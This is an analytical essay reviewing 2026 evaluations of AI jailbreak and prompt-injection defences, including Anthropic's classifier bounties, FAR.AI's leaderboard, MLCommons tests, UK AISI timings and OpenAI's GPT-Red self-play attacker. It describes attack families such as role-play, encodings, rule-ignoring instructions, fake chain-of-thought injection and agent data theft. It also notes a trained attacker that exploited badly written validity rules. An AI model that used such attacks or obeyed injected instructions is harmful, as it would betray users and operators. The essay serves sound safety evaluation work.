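In 569,000 queries to the two-stage cascade, no single attack drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. An earlier abstract of the paper presented this as evidence of protection against universal jailbreaks. However, expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort, according to a footnote in the full paper.

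Unless the system changed in the meantime, those jailbreaks were possible throughout the bounty, but its testers didn't find them. The bounty's rewards and large number of queries didn't make up for whatever advantage the experts had in skill, time and tools. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for testing various versions, but don't say whether the experts in the footnote came from any of these organisations. Davies, whose team at the UK institute works with Anthropic on the classifiers, says the team found and reported a number of attacks and helped fix them.

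Anthropic makes a similar claim about the production-grade system, saying that nobody has yet discovered a universal jailbreak for it, but the experts' success makes that claim harder to rely on. As with the first bounty, the claim also depends on the definition of "universal". The one high-risk vulnerability let an attacker get answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it counts as universal if a majority of answers at half detail is enough. Nobody in the bounty found an attack that got answers to all eight, but the two-stage result suggests that experts with automated tools might.

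Later work has made that more likely. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that a fully automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, though it doesn't specify which version.

Anthropic has since compared its own automated attacker with bounty testers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026), the company announced in October that the attacker had beaten the best human entries in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied with them in the other. Each comparison paired one of eight bounty challenges about biological weapons with one of three generations of production classifiers. The attacker finished in 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

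These are Anthropic's own figures and have not been independently validated, and the company has not yet published its planned technical report. The 24 comparisons reuse the same eight challenges, so they provide fewer than 24 independent results. If the finding holds up, the number of vulnerabilities per thousand bounty queries mainly measures how hard a system is for bounty testers to break, and a developer with a capable automated attacker could find more serious weaknesses in two days.

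## Outside testing across hazard domains and providers, 2026

When Anthropic tested its own safeguards, it knew which attacks it had trained them on. Outside testers can compare how well several companies' safeguards work by attacking their models with the same prompts. But they usually can't see the training data, so they can't tell whether a safeguard resists an attack because it generalises or because the company had already trained it on something similar.

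FAR.AI ran a comparison of this kind in the summer of 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers attacked four flagship models: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. They also attacked three slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. They sent every attack through the company's programming interface, so it had to get past any filters around the model as well as the model's own refusals.

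### Writing the requests and grading the answers

The test uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five hazard domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that are meant to be harmful whatever reason the user gives. A jailbroken model wrote the candidates, three other models rated them, and the researchers chose which to keep. Two outside experts then reviewed each request, partly to check that it would still be harmful without a stated motive. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate work overlap more.

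The other half are less technical requests with an obvious harmful purpose. These had no expert review.

As a control, Timm and colleagues sent every request ten times with no disguise and counted a request as answered if any of the ten responses passed. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Almost all the successes in the main test must therefore have come from the disguises rather than repetition.

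Three automated graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of a rubric's harmful topics it covered. To pass, an answer had to score at least 0.75 each on compliance and relevance, and at least 0.5 on coverage. The rubrics follow the method of Sharma and colleagues but count only harmful topics, so a safe answer on the same subject shouldn't pass.

People labelled 600 answers to check the graders. By these first labels, the graders missed 28.5% of the successes. Reviewers then took a second, blind look at the 84 answers on which people and graders disagreed. By the final labels, the graders missed 23.6% of the successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. Because nobody rechecked the answers on which people and graders agreed, the second look could only make the graders seem more accurate. It also changed the labels of all five GPT-5.5 answers that people had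 first labelled as successes to failures.

### From 1,500 candidates to universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from a pool of 67 components: 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something around it, 17 transform the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. Most of the components come from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The researchers usually rewrote them, because companies tend to block prompts that have circulated widely. The attacks therefore use new wording, but the underlying techniques are mostly public, and a company may well have trained its safeguards on them.

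Each attack has one component that carries the request, any number of additions, at most one transformation and possibly a follow-up. This allows more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Both sets cover the 23 request-carrying components about evenly.

The test has three stages because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. An attack goes through the stages separately for each model and domain.

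| Stage | Requests in the domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

An attack that passes the third stage counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. "Universal" has a narrower meaning here than in Anthropic's bounties, where one attack had to work on questions about four kinds of weapon. The first stage rejects few good attacks, since one that the graders would pass on 75% of requests has less than a 3% chance of failing it.

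Because the graders miss some successes, the last stage is harder to pass than it looks. If they missed 23.6% of successes on every attack, an attack that always worked would score about 76%, just above the 75% it needs. The true miss rate for such an attack may be lower, since its answers are probably easier to recognise. Even so, the test probably undercounts universal jailbreaks, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge there may be more than they report.

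### Random search and expert guidance

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An expert-guided attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer relied on a few components that had worked before and left out others. The random attacks confirmed that the omitted components made no difference or lowered the success rate. Expert-guided attacks also worked across several domains more often than random ones.

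Both methods ranked the ten combinations of these two models and five domains in nearly the same order by success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found. This is reasonable, but the red-teamer had to use the same 67 components and so had little chance to discover a different kind of weakness. The 385 attacks on Grok 4.5 also share many components, so they represent far fewer than 385 separate weaknesses.

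Random search seems to show developers which domains are weak, but not reliably how weak they are. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 1.8% of attacks found by random search worked, while almost half worked when they drew on one person's experience.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. By the $3/n$ rule for tests that find nothing, as many as 0.3% of random attacks could still be universal jailbreaks, which would be 300,000 in a space of 100 million combinations.

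The test also leaves out all attacks that adapt to the target. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but that running them on this scale would have cost too much. Another outside test, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Static obfuscation hardly worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept revising their prompts. That study counts individual successes, not universal jailbreaks, so it doesn't contradict the zeros, but it suggests that FAR.AI tested the strongest models with the kind of attack they resist best.

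### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

The simplest cost estimate divides what the researchers spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This gives about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain.

The technical report also estimates the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker takes candidates in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and runs the promising ones on 103 to make sure they are reliable. The expected cost is

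$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[8+95\,\bar s\big]\times\frac{V}{\sum_v w_v}\times R.$$

$\bar c$ is the average price of an attempt, and $\bar s$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the first check. $V$ is the number of candidates, and $w_v$ is the estimated chance that candidate $v$ passes both checks, so the fraction is the number of candidates the attacker expects to go through. $R$ is at least 1 and rises when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten copies of the same idea than one of ten different ideas. By this estimate, a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $206 instead of $24.

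When no candidate succeeds, the sum in the denominator is zero, which would make the cost infinite. Timm and colleagues therefore replace the sum with $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3. By the same rule as before, this is the highest average number of successes consistent with finding none. This substitution gives the lower bound of about $14,200 that they report for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The published $14,200 bound looks like a common cap rather than a separate estimate for each model. It is the same for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, although the companies charge different prices. It is also the same for a second hypothetical attacker, who skips the first check and runs every candidate on all 103 requests. According to the formula, if almost nothing passes the first check, an attacker who uses it should spend only about 8/103 as much as one who skips it. If $14,200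 is right for the attacker who skips the check, the bound for the attacker who checks first would be about $1,100.

The order of the models wouldn't change, but the claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold depends on the cap. Using $1,100, the costs for the two strongest models would be at least nineteen times Grok 4.5's $58. The bound also applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. All of these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

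### Whether protection in one domain predicts protection in another

The next table gives the estimated cost for the attacker who needs one jailbreak, and the share of plain requests, with no jailbreak, that the service rejected before the model started to answer. The rejection rates are averages over the two halves of the request set. Claude Fable 5's service rejected every plain request in every domain.

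| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: rejected | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: rejected | GPT-5.6 Sol: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% | 1% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% | 11% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% | 8% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% | 88% |

In four of the domains, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had universal jailbreaks, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none. No model had a universal jailbreak in biology, even though Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to break in chemistry. A buyer who saw only the biology results would have ranked all four models equal.

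The most likely reason is that these companies run a separate filter for biology. The rejection rates support this, although rejecting plain requests is neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected only 1% of plain chemistry requests but had no universal jailbreak in that domain, so some other layer must have stopped the attacks. Grok 4.5's service rejected 39% of plain chemistry requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain to break.

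Grader error may also contribute to the zeros in biology. In the labelled sample, the graders missed a third of the real successes in that domain. At that rate, an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and would usually miss the 75% threshold. But grader error can't be the whole explanation, because the expert-guided attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3.

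None of those biology jailbreaks remained in Grok 4.5, but the improvement didn't carry over to the other four domains, which had about as many universal jailbreaks as before or more. This is the closest the leaderboard comes to an experiment that holds out a hazard domain, though it isn't a controlled test because only SpaceXAI knows what it changed and which requests it trained on.

A controlled test would train one version of a safeguard on chemical requests and another on cyber requests, with the same disguises and the same false positive rate, then attack both versions in both domains. If attacks with cyber requests succeeded 60% of the time with no safeguard, 5% with the cyber-trained version and 50% with the chemistry-trained one, very little protection would have carried over from chemistry to cyber. This test would suit refusal training better than a narrow classifier like Anthropic's,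 which should fail because it is designed to cover only its own domain.

Defending even a single subject is also hard. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tried only to stop a model from helping someone make a bomb. Safety training, adversarial training and classifiers on the input and output all failed to prevent this completely. A classifier that read the whole transcript did better but could still be beaten. In 2026, Anthropic similarly began to judge answers together with the conversation.

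### Eleven hazards, plain and disguised

FAR.AI's five domains leave out most of the harmful requests that a general chatbot receives. The MLCommons benchmark covers eleven hazards, including violent crime, hate, defamation and breaches of privacy. However, it tests only single text messages, and its eight models are all openly downloadable.

Maple and colleagues keep hazards separate from attacks. They send every system each request in plain form and again in one or more disguises, with the same settings and grader. The Resilience Gap is the difference between the plain and disguised results.

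The 264 requests, 24 for each hazard, come from a public set of about 12,000. The researchers tried that set on 12 systems and kept requests that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. Among these they preferred the ones that most systems handled safely, which left room for a jailbreak to increase unsafe answers. Two people made the final choice. Because the requests were selected this way, the results without a jailbreak don't estimate how often these models misbehave in ordinary use.

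Disguising requests raised the unsafe rate most for the hazards with the lowest rates on plain requests. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, but fell slightly for sexual content, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Rates across all eleven hazards varied less on disguised requests, from 14.78% to 22.66%, than on plain ones, from 1.56% to 20.31%. On average, a hazard with a rate ten percentage points higher on plain requests had a rate only about two points higher on disguised ones.

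These systems were therefore safest on certain subjects only when those subjects were easy to recognise. FAR.AI found much larger differences between domains under attack, possibly because some commercial services add filters for particular subjects, whereas the open models probably had only refusal training. The samples are small, though; the 1.56% for violent crimes is 3 unsafe answers out of 192.

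The type of attack mattered more than the hazard. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. Maple and colleagues point out that the rate for encodings may be low partly because some models couldn't read the request.

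All of these rates are uncertain because the grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in a human-labelled sample. Its error rate on safe answers must have been lower in the main test, where it flagged only 18.65% of all answers under attack, but nobody has measured how much lower.

### A secret test set with familiar attacks

MLCommons publishes its classification of attacks, its scoring rules, the grader's error rates and results averaged over systems. It keeps the specific attacks, the disguised prompts, the code and the grader's configuration secret but lets authorised reviewers examine them. The plain requests come from a public set.

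Keeping the test prompts secret stops developers from training on them, but the attacks are not new. Maple and colleagues took all the attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and they say that the benchmark evaluates known classes of attack. A developer who has trained on role-play jailbreaks from the same papers has already covered that family, even if none of the secret prompts was included. The plain request $q$ may be in the training data too. Only the exact combination $T(q)$ is sure to be missing, so the hold-out is as weak as one made by a random split.

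A good result on a secret test therefore rules out memorised prompts, but it doesn't show whether the safeguard would resist an unfamiliar family of attacks. To find out, a tester would need the developer to disclose which families it had trained on, or would need attacks invented after training finished. Secrecy makes the first option harder, because the developer can't see the test to say which attacks it recognises.

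Test prompts are also easier to keep secret with open models. MLCommons excluded closed models partly to control what happened to its prompts. FAR.AI had to send its attacks to the companies' own services, and gave the companies its unredacted report before publication. The report helps them fix the weaknesses, but if FAR.AI uses the same 67 components again, a better score may partly reflect training on the last test.

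### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how much time experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its best-known figure is a 40-fold increase in this time for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. In his December 2025 talk, Davies said the time rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours.

If each time comes from a single discovery, the two are a thin basis for comparison, because discovery depends partly on luck. Suppose that both models were equally hard to break and that discovery times followed an exponential distribution. The second time would then be at least 40 times the first with probability

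$$\frac{1}{1+40}\approx 2.4\%.$$

Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole increase, but the true factor could be far from 40.

Davies also reports that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This agrees with FAR.AI's finding that biology is the best-protected domain, even in models with weak safeguards elsewhere. Davies found little relationship between a model's capability and how hard it was to jailbreak, and he credits the improvements in safeguards to engineering effort.

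The institute's more recent results concern cyber misuse of OpenAI's models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card, reports that the testers found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and that OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them before release.

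FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak in either model. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, since FAR.AI tested the released version. The institute's testers could also adapt their attacks, and they may have known much more about the safeguards. In earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute's testers unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models and the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some protections so that they could attack the others separately. An outsider would probably need longer to find the same attacks, so the hours the testers spent are closer to a minimum than to what a typical attacker would need.

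OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol relied heavily on the filters around it to block cyber jailbreaks. When OpenAI introduced Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, it reported that Sol had refused 59% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 91.5% for Astra. If the 59% counts only the model's own refusals, as the description suggests, about two in five of those jailbreaks got past Sol and were left for a classifier to stop.

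## GPT-Red: a trained attacker tested in new settings, 2026

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. Most of the work concerns prompt injection against models and agents, so the results don't transfer directly to classifiers that block questions about weapons. Those classifiers have to recognise a dangerous subject, whereas a model resisting prompt injection has to recognise that an instruction comes from someone with no authority to give it, even if the instruction looks as harmless as marking an email as read. A system can do one well and the other badly. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 resists nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections, but the UK AI Security Institute's testers still found universal cyber jailbreaks for it.

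The case is still useful because OpenAI tested the attacker in settings held out from its training, and sometimes on held-out models. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 with the same attacker that had helped train it, which makes some of the best scores hard to interpret.

### How self-play rewards each side

OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train automated attackers against a browser agent, as described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders learn at the same time by competing.

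Each training round starts with an ordinary agent task, such as searching files or fixing a program. The training procedure picks a defender, a harmful goal and a place for the attack, usually the output of one tool. GPT-Red sees some of the context, such as the user's latest message, and can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The defender then continues its task with that attack in place.

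Let $v$ be 1 if the attack obeys the scenario's restrictions, $s$ be 1 if it achieves its goal, and $u$ be 1 if the defender completes the user's task. Each is 0 otherwise. The exact rewards vary between environments, but a simple version is

$$R_{\text{attacker}}=v\,s,\qquad R_{\text{defender}}=(1-s)\,u.$$

Without $u$, a defender could earn full reward by ignoring every email and web page, which would make it immune to injection but useless. Without $v$, the attacker could cheat by rewriting parts of the conversation that a real attacker couldn't reach. Once the defenders learn to resist an attack, it stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. In a smaller self-play experiment, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip and recover as the defenders adapted and the attacker found new attacks.

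Most of the environments come from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary abilities, including web search, email, calendars and coding. The attacker may change one tool response or a few unimportant files, and its goals include leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting directories. Other environments cover direct prompt injection, in which a message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used roughly as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model.

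Programs and language models check that attacks are valid, but the attacker still learned to exploit badly written rules. In one example, the system prompt banned Unicode symbols and the attack asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic check counted the reply as a violation. Human testers had exploited Anthropic's rubric in a similar way.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can also settle on a single trick, as DeepMind's did in 2022 with the word "invisible". Wallace and colleagues often saw this in preliminary runs with one defender. Adding defenders with different weaknesses gave the attacker an incentive to vary its approach. To test this, they trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Some failed, which they take as evidence that the attacker had adapted to each defender.

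This is fairly weak evidence of diversity. An attack that worked once may fail the second time even on the same model. The attacks could also differ between defenders but be nearly identical against any one defender. Wallace and colleagues judge variety within a single scenario by reading examples and report no measure of similarity.

Defenders trained against a self-play attacker became more robust than those trained against a simpler attacker, a prompted model, whether or not that model could test its drafts. But the comparison used the paper's six benchmarks for direct injection, and five of them consist of attacks from OpenAI's own automated attackers, most of which were trained. The self-play defenders therefore had an advantage, because they had trained against the same kind of attacker.

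### People and GPT-Red in the same arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In it, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios cover agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. In each, the attacker controls part of one outside source, such as an email, and tries to trigger a specified harmful action.

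OpenAI built a copy of this arena and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in it. The scenarios and goals were different from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the post that announced the system, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

The 13% doesn't match any obvious measure of how people did in the competition. The share of scenarios in which somebody succeeded was at least 35.1% for every model, with Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, and the share of attempts that succeeded was at most 8.5%. The 13% also can't come from rerunning the attacks that had beaten GPT-5.1, because when Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks on the GPT model they had beaten, the attacks worked at least half the time.

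OpenAI may have replayed a wider set of human attacks on GPT-5.1, including many written for other models. This fits the description by Wallace and colleagues, who took scenarios containing human-written attacks, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. It would also explain why GPT-5.5, with a single attack and no chance to test it, did about as well as people who had been able to revise theirs. In Dziemian and colleagues' curated set of 2,679 successful attacks, only 109 were against GPT-5.1, and attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. If OpenAI used that set or one like it, it compared an attacker that adapted to GPT-5.1 with people whose attacks were mostly aimed at other models.

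OpenAI could also have used only some of the scenarios or graded them differently. But if its copy matches the original, and a scenario counts as broken when anyone succeeds in it, people broke at least 35% of the scenarios. GPT-Red's lead over them would then be at most 2.4 to 1 instead of more than 6 to 1.

The conditions differed in other ways too.

| Condition | People in the competition | GPT-Red in OpenAI's copy |
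|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Fewer against GPT-5.1 than any other model | Repeated tests on GPT-5.1, with no limit matched to people's |
| Time | GPT-5.1 joined for the second of two waves, which took two weeks together | Not reported |
| Feedback | The agent's response, and a judge's verdict on request | The target's responses through a testing tool |
| Knowledge of the task | The conversation so far and the exact target action | A similar view of the scenario |
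| Goal | Trigger the action and usually hide it from the user | Trigger the action; no mention of hiding it |

The comparison is reasonable on feedback, since both sides could see what the target did and try again. GPT-Red may have had somewhat more feedback, because in training its testing tool often returned the probabilities the target assigned to each word, as well as verdicts from judging models. It could also write code to test many variants in parallel. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes it as running far more attacks than any team could by hand. Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 at equal numbers of tests but describe no such comparison with people.

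The requirement to hide the attack could matter as much as the number of attempts. In most scenarios, a human attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final reply gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. Against some of the most robust models, 24% to 46% of the attempts that triggered the harmful action also met this standard, so dropping it would have raised the number of human successes against these models two- to fourfold.

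So the comparison isn't fair on attempts or time, and it may not be fair on the goal. It still shows that GPT-Red can break GPT-5.1 in most of the unfamiliar scenarios tested, which is what a developer would want from an automated tester. Wallace and colleagues say it doesn't show that GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack.

### New settings, but mostly older targets

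A test with ten data-theft scenarios better isolates the effect of attack training. The target was Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red used a different testing system from the one it had trained with, choosing which scenario to attack next and using what it learned from one scenario in others. The baseline was GPT-5.5, given instructions and the same testing system. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so the main difference between them was the attack training.

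GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks and used fewer tokens. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times, which shows how much the results vary between runs, but there were only ten tasks, so each is worth ten percentage points. The tasks also aren't independent, because what an attacker learns on one can help it with the next.

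GPT-Red also attacked a live agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It was given a description of the agent and practised on a simulation that closely mirrored the real one. It then cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. With only one target, the test gives no success rate, but it shows that attacks found in a simulation can work on a deployed system.

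All three tests used a new setting, and the Codex test also used a new testing system. The targets were probably easier to attack than those in training, because GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, while the arena used GPT-5.1 and the Codex test used a small version of GPT-5.4. Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT versions, up to GPT-5.2, that had been left out of that training. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

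In the arena data, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, worked on Opus. An attacker trained on strong defenders should therefore do well on older, weaker ones, even if it has learned little that would help against the next generation.

The most informative target would be a model that is newer than any GPT-Red trained against and was not itself trained on GPT-Red attacks. GPT-5.6 is newer than those models, but its training included GPT-Red attacks.

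### A 0.05% failure rate against a familiar attacker

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, averaged over all of GPT-Red's attempts in held-out environments.

The environments were new to Sol, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. Sol had therefore trained on the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to produce, while GPT-Red had never trained against Sol because its training stopped at GPT-5.5. HarmBench's GCG-trained model likewise resisted GCG attacks better than the Llama 2 models did, but it did not outperform them on a wider set of attacks.

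The headline rate averages over all attempts, including weak ones. One of OpenAI's benchmarks collects strong attacks from a single family, fake chain-of-thought, in which the attacker's text imitates the target's private reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The other 4.1% succeeded, about 80 times the headline rate. An attacker who knew which family worked best would have little reason to use the others.

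Other tests of GPT-5.6 held out different things, and their results vary enormously.

| Test | What was held out or new | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | Environments | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red live in the arena copy | Scenarios | Under 4% |
| Strong GPT-Red attacks, separate datasets and coding tasks | The strongest attacks, or whole sets of tasks | 11% to just under 50% |
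| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Attackers | 0%, after correcting one grading error |

For the third row, Wallace and colleagues measured how well GPT-Red's attacks worked on a defender. They then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left out of training one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all the injection environments for agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one.

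These rates are much higher than 0.05% largely because the attacks had already succeeded against another model. Some of the apparent failures are also grading errors. But the attacker is still the one used in training, and a strong attack in the test may use the same trick as a weak one in training. The coding tasks are a better hold-out because they change the whole setting, though they still don't test a different attacker.

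The human attacks come from attackers other than GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 stopped all of them. But they are old and fixed, and people wrote them for other models. The human methods also overlap with GPT-Red's. OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought a novel class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red found, but Dziemian and colleagues found the same strategy in 13,878 submissions from the competition, where it had the highest success rate of the strategies they identified. Training against GPT-Red would therefore have prepared GPT-5.6 for one of the most successful human techniques.

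A live test with human attackers would be more informative and fairer than a replay of the 2025 set, because people could revise their attacks in response to Sol's behaviour. Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection.

### Another trained attacker on the same model

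*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports an outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper and less robust model in the same family, then ran it unchanged on Sol in a set of agent tasks called AgentDyn. Across all the tasks, the attacker succeeded 2.9% of the time with one attempt and 7.3% with up to ten. The rates were 7.9% and 16.7% on tasks involving GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 0.3% and 2.5% on everyday tasks.

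The 2.9% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.05%, though it is nearly 60 times as high, because AgentDyn tests indirect injection through material the agent reads. GPT-Red's rate of under 4% in the arena copy is a closer comparison. The outside attacker did about as well, so there is no sign that Sol is much weaker against an unfamiliar attacker. But this is poor evidence that Sol is strong, because the researchers had no budget to train their attacker on Sol, and they describe the transferred attack as weak.

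An earlier version of the attacker had a success rate of 6.1% on Terra with ten attempts, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 45.0%. A developer who had stopped testing at 6.1% would have missed most of what the attacker could learn to do. The attacker's 7.3% success rate on Sol is close to Terra's starting point, so further training might raise it substantially too, although Sol might resist better.

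The Decoder's article *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that about 3.8% of the stronger injections still succeed against Sol. It compares this rate to Claude Opus 4.5's and notes that many injections would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

The AgentDyn results suggest that repeating an attack helps less than the success rate of a single attempt would imply. If ten attempts at 2.9% were independent, at least one would succeed in 26% of cases, but *Climbing the Hill* reports 7.3%. Successes must be concentrated in certain tasks, so an attacker gains less from repeating an attack than from choosing a vulnerable target. The difference between GitHub and everyday tasks is consistent with this.

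A model can also resist injection by doing less of what its user wants. OpenAI says that Sol's normal abilities are unaffected and that it tested Sol for excessive refusals. The outside test partly supports this, since Sol completed 78.1% of the GitHub tasks and 73.8% of the everyday ones while under attack. Without completion rates for the same tasks with no attack, it isn't clear how much the attacks, or Sol's caution, lowered these rates.

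### What still needs people

GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, attacks in images, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Wallace and colleagues plan to expand its training on all three. The first gap matters because Scale AI's human testers did best in multi-turn conversations, and the third because it covers the weapons questions that Anthropic's classifiers are built to block. GPT-Red's training for such jailbreaks also rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible user conversation. This makes the attacks more realistic but would probably exclude many of the ciphers and odd formats in Anthropic's automated test.

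People also decide where GPT-Red may attack. In most of its training, it receives a scenario, a goal and one place to insert text, so it can search thoroughly within a situation people have already thought of. It won't normally discover that an agent trusts a kind of file nobody had considered, or that two harmless permissions become dangerous together. OpenAI says it will continue human and outside red teaming alongside GPT-Red, with layered safeguards and live monitoring. The arena tests left out those additional safeguards, so real attackers should succeed less often than GPT-Red did there.

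*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) generates attacks from written policies instead of agent scenarios. This method can cover every rule a developer has written down, including subjects with no collected example attacks. It also suits the content jailbreaks that GPT-Red has trained on less. But a policy against revealing private data doesn't specify which email, calendar entry or code comment an attacker might control, so testing an agent would still require scenarios like OpenAI's.
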